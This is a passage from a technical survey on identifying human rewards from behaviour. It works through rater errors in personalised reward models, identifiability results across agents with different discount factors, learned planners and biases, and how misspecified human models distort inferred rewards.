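The method in the last row starts from a stronger pretrained reward model than the others, so the row above it is the fair comparison. There, meta-learning gains 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit. Variational preference learning gains nothing, although it gained 25 points on two simulated users. LoRe, which Barreto and colleagues say has the same architecture as the reward-feature model, does slightly better than a single reward on Reddit and worse on PRISM.

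The contrast arises partly because the simulations kept only comparisons on which users disagreed. Real raters agree on many comparisons, and a single reward function can predict those. They may also be inconsistent, which would limit the accuracy of any method.

### Where a rater's errors go

All five models allow for random error by assigning some probability to a rater picking the lower-scoring response. None has a separate term for an individual rater's mistakes.

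A rater who answers some questions at random distorts the trade-offs a reward model infers, which a plain change of scale does not. Suppose that when she pays attention, she picks the better response 95% of the time if the rewards differ by 3, and 73% of the time if they differ by 1. If she answers 40% of the questions at random, these figures fall to 77% and 64%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her answers would then infer reward differences of 1.2 and 0.57. Her preferences would look weaker than they are, which alone wouldn't matter to a helper who serves only her, but the ratio between the two differences would also fall from 3 to 2.1.

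A consistent mistake does more harm. Suppose another rater wants accurate answers but wrongly believes that longer answers are more accurate, so they pick the longer response 90% of the time. Someone who just enjoys long answers might make the same choices.

| Model | Effect of the careless rater | Effect of the rater who mistakes length for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Wider spread of scores | Higher average score for long responses |
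| MixDPO | More weight on low values of *c* | Higher shared reward for long responses |
| Variational preference learning | An uninformative code, or one for weak preferences | A code for liking length |
| Reward features | Personal weights nearer zero | Personal weights that favour length |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Personal weights nearer zero, and more influence on *w*₀ | Personal weights that favour length |

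The personalised models give long answers to both raters who chose by length, which badly serves the one who wanted accuracy. If most raters share her mistake, the parts of the model shared by all users also learn it, and a new user starts out with it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include irrational choices as well as differences in taste. In one of their simulations, some options are worth a lot to half the raters and nothing to the other half, and they say that irrationality or unobserved variables could produce such a spread. Their method correctly flags these options but doesn't show which cause produced the spread.

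The extra influence in the last row of the table comes from the factor *a*<sub>i</sub>, which Cai and colleagues intend for users with "unique or inconsistent feedback". Someone with unusual tastes should get more weight, but someone who answers at random should get less, because their expected loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 per comparison, whatever the model learns. With Cai and colleagues' smoothing setting and a threshold of 0.55, a user with a loss of 0.69 gets a weight of 0.57, while an easily predicted user with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.43.

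On PRISM, this weighting raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users only from 37.2% to 37.9%. Such low figures could be due to chance, so they don't show that these users have unusual tastes or are careless. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each user had 10 test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

### Tests with known errors

Poddar and colleagues tested their method at known error rates by flipping a share of the answers that the encoder reads about each simulated user, then checking how well the model predicted that user's real preferences. With 25% of the answers flipped, it still beat methods that use one reward for everyone, and more answers per user helped. With 50% flipped, the answers carried no information and the model did as well as a single shared reward.

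More answers help because random errors average out. If two types of user give opposite answers to every question and a quarter of the answers are flipped at random, going with the majority identifies the type 75% of the time from two answers and 93% of the time from eight. This works only because the flips are independent. For the rater who mistakes length for accuracy, more answers would make the encoder more certain of the wrong code. A user who flipped every answer would look exactly like the other type, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner.

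Poddar and colleagues say that their argument is more about people who reasonably want different things than about irrationality, and that other models of human error could be added to theirs. They also list their reliance on synthetic users as a limitation. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users never err, because they always pick the response with the higher true score. In a further test, they used published reward models as the users and adapted to each with 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat a shared reward in most cases. Those reward models were trained on real people's choices, so they may reproduce people's biases, but nobody knows which of their scores reflect a bias.

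The experimenter knows what simulated users want, so a simulation could include raters with consistent biases and score a method against their true rewards. It could show whether the method works despite a particular kind of error, but not how often real raters make that error.

With real raters, a model can be tested only on how well it predicts their other choices. For the rater who wants accuracy but picks the longer response 90% of the time, a model that has learned to favour length predicts her choices correctly about 90% of the time. A model that scored responses by accuracy, which is what she wants, would be right only about half the time if length and accuracy were unrelated.

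## When differences between agents identify the reward

Knowing that the snack-taker's discount factor is 0.2 does not identify her reward, since a snack worth 3 and a health benefit worth 10 lead to the same choices as values of 1 and 0. The choices of a man with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would identify it. If the snack is worth 3 and the benefit 10, he compares 3 with 5 and takes the snack only 12% of the time. If they are worth 1 and 0, he takes it 73% of the time, as she does. This works because the two share a reward and the observer already knows how their planning differs.

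### One reward for every value function

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies entropy-regularised agents. Such an agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how random its choices are. Its best policy is a softmax with inverse temperature 1/λ. The value function *v*(*s*) is the total that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, including the entropy bonus.

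Suppose the observer knows the policy π, the discount factor γ, λ and how the environment responds to each action. Cao and colleagues prove that she can then choose any value function she likes, and exactly one reward will fit both it and the policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward has *nk* numbers. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The *n* missing numbers are the values of the states. The 2026 lecture note on offline IRL uses a function Φ to describe the same family of rewards.

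As an example, take a woman who moves between home and the gym, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The table gives her behaviour and two of the rewards that explain it:

| Action | How often she takes it | Reward if both places have value 0 | Reward if home has value 0 and the gym 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 73% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Go to the gym | 27% | −1.3 | −5.8 |
| Stay at the gym | 50% | −0.7 | −0.2 |
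| Leave the gym | 50% | −0.7 | 4.3 |

If all values are set to 0, the reward is the logarithm of her choice probabilities, so it restates her behaviour much as *R*<sub>π</sub> does. If the gym's value is set to 5, the reward implies that she hates going there and loves leaving. Cao and colleagues remark that many maximum-entropy methods in effect treat the value function as constant, and so tacitly assume that the agent cares only about the immediate reward.

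### A second agent with the same reward

Watching a second gym member with the same reward and surroundings but a discount factor of 0.5 would show which of the two rewards is right. If it is the reward with all values at 0, she behaves exactly like the first woman. If it is the other reward, she stays 96% of the time when she is at home but only 10% of the time when she is at the gym.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but different known discount factors, or act in different known environments, their policies together generally determine the reward up to an added constant. The proof requires the two settings to differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies unchanged. Amin and Singh's observer also uses several environments, but recovers the reward only up to an added constant and a rescaling. Cao and colleagues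 avoid the rescaling because their observer knows λ, which fixes the reward's scale.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They fitted a reward to the policy of one agent with γ = 0.95 six times, each from a random starting point. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy to within an error on the order of 0.0001, yet they were far from the true reward. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the researchers had already used the exact policy and transition probabilities. When they added the policy of a second agent with γ = 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

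The two discount factors in that experiment are far apart, which makes the reward estimate less sensitive to error. In the snack example, the worth of the benefit is the difference between the two people's log-odds of taking the snack divided by the difference between their discount factors, or 3/0.3 = 10. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds shifts this estimate by about 0.3. If the discount factors were 0.2 and 0.21, the same error would shift it by 10.

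### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues' requirement that the settings differ enough is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action *a*, let *T*<sub>a</sub> be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let *I* be the identity matrix. Stack one block of rows per action:

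$$A = \begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & -(I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}) \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & -(I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}) \end{pmatrix}$$

The superscripts mark the two agents' environments. The matrix *A* has 2*n* columns, one for each agent's value of each state. The agents' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of *A*, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2*n* − 1. The rank cannot reach 2*n* because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

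For the two gym members, the actions are staying put and switching places, and *n* = 2:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 1 & -0.9 & -1 & 0.5 \\ -0.9 & 1 & 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top two rows are for staying and the bottom two for switching. The fourth row equals the sum of the first two minus the third, and the first three are independent. The rank is therefore 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so these two women are enough to determine the reward. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, the rank would be 2. Adding ten thousand more people with that discount factor and the same surroundings would not raise it, because they would all behave identically.

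When only the discount factors differ, Rolland and colleagues need just the differences between the actions' transition tables, which must have rank *n* − 1. One of their examples has three states and two actions, and the difference between its tables is

$$T_{a_1}-T_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. The column of zeros means that neither action changes the chance of moving straight to the third state, and two people's choices are not enough to determine what that state is worth. A reward that fits both of them can even mispredict somebody with another discount factor, in which case observing that person provides new information about the reward. With three different discount factors, the full matrix has rank 8, which is the 3 × 3 − 1 that three agents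 need. Adding more people with the same two discount factors would not have been enough.

When an observer estimates the transition tables from data, small errors can raise the matrix's rank and make it pass a test that the true matrix fails. As a safety margin, Rolland and colleagues require that, if each estimated table is within ε of the truth, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix (a measure of how far it is from losing another rank) exceed ε√(2*k*) times the larger discount factor. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

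### What nobody can influence

In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues always found the required rank of 35. But random environments are an easy test because every action in them affects everything. Real environments include things an agent's actions may not affect, such as weather, market prices and other people's decisions. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of agents is enough to determine the reward.

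Suppose the gym member's reward also depends on whether it is sunny. Adding 5 to the reward of every action on sunny days changes none of her choices, because she can't affect the weather. The same is true of everyone else, whatever their discount factors and however often the sun shines where they live. We can learn from their choices whether they prefer the gym when it is sunny, but not whether they like sunshine itself.

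This ambiguity does not harm a helper who also cannot change the weather. Rolland and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. Each agent faced a different distribution of winds, and adding agents beyond the fourth did not narrow the set of possible rewards any further, so the reward remained ambiguous. Yet a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new distribution of winds. The ambiguity would harm a helper who could control the exogenous variable. For example, someone advising the gym member on whether to move to a sunnier city would need the number that her choices do not reveal.

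Restricting the reward can make up for missing variation. Rolland and colleagues also study a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. Two firms give a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires 799. If the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the matrix has the full rank of 803, and the data determine all three weights exactly. The knowledge that only these three quantities matter has to come from outside the data, in this case from economic theory.

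A state-only reward, which doesn't depend on the action, is another such restriction. Cao and colleagues show that if some state-only reward explains a single agent's policy, that policy can be enough to determine the reward. With two or more actions, the test for whether it is enough is the same one Rolland and colleagues use for two agents with different discount factors, so assuming a state-only reward can replace observing a second agent.

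### Unknown discount factors

All of these results require the observer to know each agent's discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, drop that requirement but still assume that all agents share one reward. Their motivating examples include intensive-care doctors who share a goal but take patients off ventilators at different speeds.

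With one agent, a different reward can hide a wrong discount factor completely. In this setting, the reward depends on the state the agent reaches. If the true discount factor is γ\* and the observer assumes γ, the reward

$$R'(s) = R(s) + (\gamma^* - \gamma)\,V(s)$$

explains the behaviour equally well, where *V* is the agent's value function. Suppose that arriving at the gym has a reward of 1 and everything afterwards is worth 10. With γ\* = 0.9, arriving counts for 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An observer who assumes 0.5 can raise the reward to 5, and arriving still counts for 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. With several agents and one shared reward, a single change to the reward has to offset everybody's wrong discount factor at once. That is usually harder, because their value functions differ.

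Yao and colleagues propose two algorithms that search over combinations of discount factors and look for the best reward for each. Both algorithms use Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next combination to try based on the results so far.

- The linear-programming version is for agents that always act optimally. It chooses the reward that makes the smallest gap between an agent's own action and the alternatives as large as possible, counting only cases where such a gap can exist, and it penalises large rewards. A simpler version, which adds up the gaps over all agents, sometimes gives several agents the same discount factor even though they behave differently.
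- The maximum-entropy version is for softmax-type agents. It looks for a reward whose policies match how often each agent encounters each feature. The usual shortcut is to maximise a likelihood that gives later actions less weight, but Yao and colleagues prove that this can fail when the discount factors are unknown. The discount factors then also set the weights, so the method can improve its score by changing them instead of explaining the behaviour better.

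For any guess at the discount factors, Yao and colleagues prove conditions under which no reward fits all the agents and others under which exactly one does, up to a constant, though that reward may be wrong. They also point out that each extra agent adds more equations than unknowns, so it should become harder to find a reward that fits all the agents when the guess is wrong.

They checked this in three small environments, trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three agents, only the true combination allowed a reward that reproduced every agent's behaviour. With two agents in the simplest environment, every combination allowed such a reward. About 40% of the rewards they found this way transferred badly to new tasks.

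Yao and colleagues conclude that, with enough agents, the maximum-entropy version can identify both the reward and the discount factors. The evidence is encouraging but not a proof. Some of the extra equations may be redundant, and a search in steps of 0.01 can miss an exact fit between two steps. The algorithm also accepts approximate matches, so, as they acknowledge, it allows more solutions than the theory does.

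In the main experiments, each with three agents, the linear-programming version ranked the discount factors correctly but didn't recover their values, which is unsurprising because an optimal agent often behaves identically over a range of discount factors. Its rewards still transferred well, with average errors of 0.009, 0.039 and 0 in the three environments. The maximum-entropy version had errors of 0.21, 0.040 and 0, and the 0.21 came from a wrong reward for one state.

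The counting argument also depends on each agent making many different choices. Suppose three people share the reward of 3 for the snack and 10 for the benefit, have discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and face only the original choice. They take the snack 73%, 12% and 0.7% of the time. Each row of the table reproduces these figures exactly:

| Snack | Benefit | Discount factors | Better option without discounting |
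|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Benefit |
| 3 | 20 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 | Benefit |
| −6 | −10 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | Snack |

In the last row, everyone dislikes both options, and the least patient person picks the "benefit" because it delays the unpleasantness. Even the order of the discount factors is reversed. Each additional person adds one choice frequency and one unknown discount factor, so data from a million people would not rule out any of the three rows.

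### When rewards differ as well

Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both rewards and discount factors vary, which is the realistic case for a population. Their formula for *R*′ shows that if each person may have her own reward, that reward can compensate for an error in her discount factor. The observer can then assign everybody the wrong discount factor and still reproduce all their behaviour, however many people she watches.

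A population prior that favours similar rewards across people would make some of these assignments less probable, since the corrections spread the rewards out. How much less probable depends on how similar the modeller expects rewards to be. If people actually want different things, the prior could also push the observer away from the truth.

A safer approach is to vary the conditions for each person. Rolland and colleagues note that one agent in a changing environment can replace several agents, as long as the reward stays the same and the agent adapts to each change. The woman at the gym could then be compared with herself under different conditions, so nobody else would need to share her tastes.

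A deadline can also supply the variation. With one step left, an agent's choices reflect only the immediate reward and the final reward. With two steps left, they also reflect what the next state is worth. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent's changing behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward for each action stays the same over time, the observer knows the discount factor and the final reward, and the agent can reach enough different states. In an example with three states, seven steps are enough.

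### Varying the delay

The delay before the health benefit is the natural thing to vary for the snack-taker. The table shows how often she takes the snack, worth 3, under three accounts of what she wants. In the last column she doesn't discount, but the benefit itself is worth less to her the later it comes: 10 immediately, 2 after one step, 0.4 after two and nothing after a very long time.

| Delay | Impatient, benefit worth 10 | Patient, benefit worth 2 | Patient, benefit worth less when late |
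|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 73% | 0.1% |
| One step | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Two steps | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Very long | 95% | 73% | 95% |

The first two accounts agree only at a delay of one step, and they differ most when the benefit is immediate.

The observer doesn't need to know how she discounts. If the benefit comes after a very long delay, an impatient person is choosing between the snack and practically nothing, so log-odds of 3 in favour of the snack mean that it is worth 3. With no delay, the log-odds are −7, so the benefit is worth 10. This also works for hyperbolic discounting, as long as an immediate benefit gets full weight and a very distant one gets none. If the inverse temperature is unknown but constant, the observer still learns that the benefit is worth 10/3 times as much as the snack.

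Such a test could supply the information missing from population data. Suppose an observer runs it on a random sample and finds that 80% of those who take the snack at a delay of one step are impatient. She can then start with an 80% probability that a newcomer who has made only that choice is impatient. That is well above the 1/8 at which steering the newcomer towards health becomes worthwhile.

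But the last column matches the first at every delay. Cao and colleagues show that this problem is general. If rewards may change from one time step to the next, any choice of value functions before the final step gives a reward that fits the behaviour, so the original ambiguity returns. Observing more delays cannot help, because each one adds another reward that the observer can adjust. A helper who would steer the impatient woman towards health should let the woman in the last column have the snack, because the benefit is worth only 2 to her after one step.

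Sometimes one account is clearly more sensible. A painkiller that arrives after the headache has gone is worth less. It is harder to see why good health at 60 should matter less because she is 30 when she decides. We base these judgments on what we know about headaches and health, since the choices in the table would be the same under either account.

### What each result holds fixed

Each result gets its answer by letting one thing vary and holding others still:

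| Result | What varies | What stays fixed or has to be known |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, two agents | Discount factor or environment, both known | One shared reward; softmax-type choice with known λ |
| Cao and colleagues, deadline | Time left | One agent's reward at every step; known discount factor, final reward and λ |
| Rolland and colleagues, features | Discount factor or environment, both known | One shared reward, built from known features; softmax-type choice with known λ |
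| Yao and colleagues | Discount factors, unknown | One shared reward that depends only on the state; one known environment; exponential discounting; optimal choice, or softmax-type choice with known λ |
| Delay test | Delay | One person's reward, whatever the delay; constant inverse temperature; full weight for an immediate benefit and none for a very distant one |

Relaxing the assumption about noise quickly weakens the conclusions. Suppose the man (discount factor 0.5) and the woman (0.2) from the earlier example each have their own unknown inverse temperature. Her preference for the snack then shows only that it is worth more than a fifth of the benefit, and his preference for the benefit shows only that the snack is worth less than half of it, so any value in between is consistent with their preferences.

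Rolland and colleagues extend their results to other forms of noise, but the observer still has to know which form applies. They leave open whether any of these forms describes people better.

Every row of the table also depends on the assumption that agents pursue their rewards. If the observer instead assumed that both gym members pursue the opposite of their rewards, as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner does, the same matrix would still have rank 3. She would recover −*R*, again up to a constant, and fit the data just as well.

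## Estimating the planner, and what a wrong one does

Modellers who don't know how people plan can try to estimate the planner from data, or assume a plausible one and accept some error. Assuming one can go badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a helper acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

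### A neural network as the planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner along with the rewards. Their planner is a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. That algorithm repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states next to it. The network *f* takes a map *w* and a reward function *R* and returns a policy. Its weights θ determine how it plans, so different weights can represent different biases. Fitting the model means minimising

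$$\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(w_i, R_i),\, \pi_i\big)$$

where π<sub>i</sub> is the person's policy on map *i* and *L* measures how badly the network predicts it. Gradient descent can adjust the weights, the rewards or both.

All the maps share one set of weights, so the model assumes that the person plans the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. The assumption also isn't enough to separate reward from planning, because a planner that minimises reward fits just as well if every reward has its sign reversed. They therefore tested two algorithms, each with a further assumption.

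The known-rewards algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants on some of the maps. It fits the weights on those maps, then keeps them fixed while it infers the rewards on the others. Suppose the observer of the snack-taker knows that a prize is worth 10 to her, and sees her treat it as if it were worth 2 when it comes one step later. The observer learns that her discount factor is 0.2 and can correct for it when interpreting her choices between snacks and health, provided she discounts health the same way as prizes.

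The near-optimal algorithm needs no known rewards, but assumes that people plan fairly well:

1. Simulate optimal agents on random maps and fit the weights to their behaviour.
2. Keep those weights fixed and infer a first set of rewards from the real demonstrations.
3. Starting from these weights and rewards, adjust both together.

Starting near optimality works as a prior on planners. In an interview with Shah, Daniel Filan pointed out that the strength of this prior depends on the step size and the length of training, much as the width of MandRIL's prior does. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control.

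### Five biases and what the algorithms recovered

The demonstrators moved around grids of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated five biases:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but doesn't foresee that a smaller one on the way will tempt her, and stops there.
- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it.
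- A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so distant rewards don't affect her plans.
- An overconfident agent underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- An underconfident agent overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

With an optimal agent added, and a version of each agent with softmax noise, there were 12 demonstrators. Each supplied 8,000 policies, and the known-rewards algorithm got the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner earns by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could earn. The table averages the scores that Shah and colleagues report for individual demonstrators:

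| Planner used to infer the rewards | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network fitted to softmax agents | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
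| Exact model of an optimal agent | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. Much of the advantage comes from not having to know whether the demonstrator is noisy. On the noise-free demonstrators, learning the bias gained at most 0.4 points over assuming optimality with the same kind of network.

Replacing the network with an exact calculation gained 9 points on those demonstrators, even though the exact model wrongly treated five of the six as optimal. The network is an imprecise planner, so the inferred rewards reflect its errors as well as the demonstrator's. For the optimal demonstrator, who has no bias to learn, the exact model scored 98.1, while the two learning algorithms scored 86.9 and 88.5. One reason for the gap is that the network updates its values only ten times, so information about a reward travels roughly ten squares. Shah told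 Filan he thought ten updates were too few for the network to represent optimal planning exactly.

Shah and colleagues conclude that using an inexact planner hurts performance far more than learning the bias helps it. This is true for noise-free demonstrators. With noise, the exact model scored only 48.1, far below either learning algorithm, and the results don't include an exact planner designed for noisy behaviour.

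The task is also forgiving because, as Shah explained to Filan, the score depends mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. If a biased demonstrator eventually reaches that square, even by a strange route, an observer that assumes optimality can usually identify it. The exact model's lowest noise-free score, 87.5, was for the myopic agent, which may never reach the square.

Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were about as useful as random ones, yet this version predicted behaviour best. A modeller who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked it. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 69% of moves correctly on average, compared with 61% for the version with the near-optimal start and 24% for the exact model. All these figures are low partly because several moves are often equally good. The version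 without the near-optimal start also scored exactly 2.6 for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrator and that the planner alone accounted for the predictions.

Newer methods also need restrictions or extra data. Yao and colleagues learn only the planner's discount factor. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), like the known-rewards algorithm, needs suitable training data.

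### Estimating only the reliability

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate only the inverse temperature *c*. In a calibration phase, they tell a person which reward to pursue, watch what she does, and choose the *c* that makes her behaviour most probable. They then use this *c* to infer a reward they don't know.

The simulations used grids with tiles of four colours, where a reward function gives each colour a number. Calibration used 20 answers, and inference used only five. When the simulated people followed the softmax rule, the fitted *c* worked almost as well as the true one. Fixing *c* at 1 did much worse for people whose true *c* was lower, because it overestimated their reliability, but made little difference for people whose true *c* was higher.

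A small example shows why. Suppose a person prefers one of two options by 1, and an observer who starts out thinking either preference equally likely sees the person choose once. A helper can act on that choice or wait. Acting gains 1 if the choice reflects the person's preference and loses 5 if it was a mistake, so it is worthwhile only if the observer is more than 83% sure. If the person's *c* is 1 and the observer knows it, she is 73% sure, and the helper waits. If she overestimates *c* as 3, she is 95% sure, and the helper acts even though 27% of such choices are mistakes, losing 0.61 on average. If the true *c* is 3 and she assumes it is 1, the helper waits for a second choice. If that choice agrees with the first, she is 88% sure and the helper acts, so underestimating *c* has delayed the help.

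Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version. If a person never makes mistakes, her true reward is among the best-fitting rewards for any *c* the observer assumes. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed *c* rises.

They also tested whether fitting *c* can compensate for a bias that the model leaves out. It helped with myopia and with a tendency to attend only to the most intense moments, but not with optimism about how likely good outcomes are. Regret was scaled so that acting at random scores 1. For a simulated person with the first two biases, it was 0.37 with *c* fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted *c* and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart.

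The best-fitting *c* for a myopic person was about the same whatever reward she pursued, so a value estimated in calibration also worked for new rewards. For an optimistic person, the best-fitting *c* changed with the reward. At a discount factor of 0.1, softmax choice fitted the myopic person's behaviour very well, but the method still did worse than the exact model because nearly every reward fitted about equally well.

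In the user study, seven people controlled an agent on slippery ground, which made good demonstrations hard to give, and also compared pairs of paths. Each person did this for five assigned rewards, and Ghosal and colleagues fitted *c* on four of them to use for the fifth. The fitted *c* improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were already nearly optimal. The gain was especially large when the method could choose which kind of question to ask. The study was small, and the method needs people to adopt a reward on request, which Ghosal and colleagues describe as assuming that they can "incept" a reward into someone's head.

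Even a perfect estimate of reliability wouldn't correct the original snack example, because the impatient and patient readings both have a *c* of 1.

### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose everyone in a population discounts by a factor of 0.2, but the model assumes nobody discounts. The model is misspecified because its assumed planner differs from the real one. The snack is worth 3 to everyone, and the health benefit is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 across people.

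At a delay of one step, someone who values the benefit at 10 acts as if it were worth 2. The model therefore infers an average value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the values follow a normal distribution, the benefit is worth more than the snack to 92% of people, but the model puts this share at only 16%. If the benefit should count in full, a helper who trusted the model would give the wrong option to 76% of people (92% − 16%), even with perfect knowledge of everyone's policy.

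Now suppose the observer has only a few choices from each person, so her estimate of each person's apparent value for the benefit has a standard error of 2. For simplicity, assume she knows that the apparent values have a standard deviation of 1 across people, and that she estimates their average to be 2. With *M* people, the standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{(1^2+2^2)/M}$.

Then she meets a newcomer who really is patient, so the model is right about how this person plans. The benefit is worth 6 to the newcomer, and a few choices correctly suggest 6, again with a standard error of 2. The last column combines this with the population prior by the usual shrinkage formula:

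| People observed | Standard error of the average | Standard deviation of the prior for a newcomer | Estimate for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 2.8 |

With data on ten people, the helper still offers the newcomer the health benefit, because 3.1 is more than the snack's 3. With data on 100, the helper wrongly switches to the snack. An observer who had allowed for the other people's impatience would have had a prior centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and estimated 6.6.

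The observer also becomes more certain of the wrong average as she observes more people. Her estimate is about 11 standard errors from the true average of 10 after ten people and 113 after 1,000. Her prior for a new person stops narrowing at a standard deviation of 1, because people's apparent values differ by that much.

Pooling does less damage when people's biases differ in direction. If half the population counted the benefit at 0.2 times its value and half at 1.8 times, the average apparent value would still be 10, but the standard deviation would be about 10 instead of 5. The prior would therefore pull estimates for newcomers toward the average less than it should.

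Observing other behaviour may not reveal a shared bias. Shah gave Filan a similar example, in which an observer sees someone eat cake and has to decide whether she cares about her lifespan. Filan objected that the observer would also see her put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that an observer who assumes people act optimally could conclude that they mind dying in violent accidents but not dying from the effects of eating cake. In the snack example, varying the delay would expose the false assumption of patience only if the benefit had to have the same value at every delay in the model.

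### Do small errors stay small?

A discount factor of 0.2 is very different from 1. If the true factor were 0.9, the model would infer an average value of 9 instead of 10, which would rarely matter. Since Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification in all but perhaps very narrow domains, it matters whether small errors in the planner usually have such small effects.

Large errors can do harm. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares the correct model of a simulated person's bias with a softmax model. Using the wrong model damaged the inferred rewards far more than the differences between the biases did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies mistakes about which options a person could choose from. Suppose a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging without a real chance to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot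 that thinks she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of her true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions are continuous, they can take any assumed planner and any data set and construct a real planner that is as close to the assumed one as desired, yet leads to a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. They do this by making the person extremely attracted to exactly the actions in the data set. Each of these actions occupies a minute part of a continuous range, so the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice.

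They also prove a reassuring result. Let θ\* be the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ the inferred ones. Let π\* be the person's real policy and π̃ the policy that the model predicts, both for the true reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies agree and grows as the model assigns less probability to the person's actual actions. Halving this error in the planner halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The bound requires a single best-fitting reward and a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose it more often, raising it further must not make her choose it less often. κ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. Hong and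 colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the condition.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the benefit is worth 10 to the snack-taker and the modeller knows only that it is worth between 0 and 10. Assuming patience then gives a KL divergence of about 4.5 and a κ of about 0.0009, so the bound on the squared error is about 10,000, while the actual squared error is (10 − 2)² = 64.

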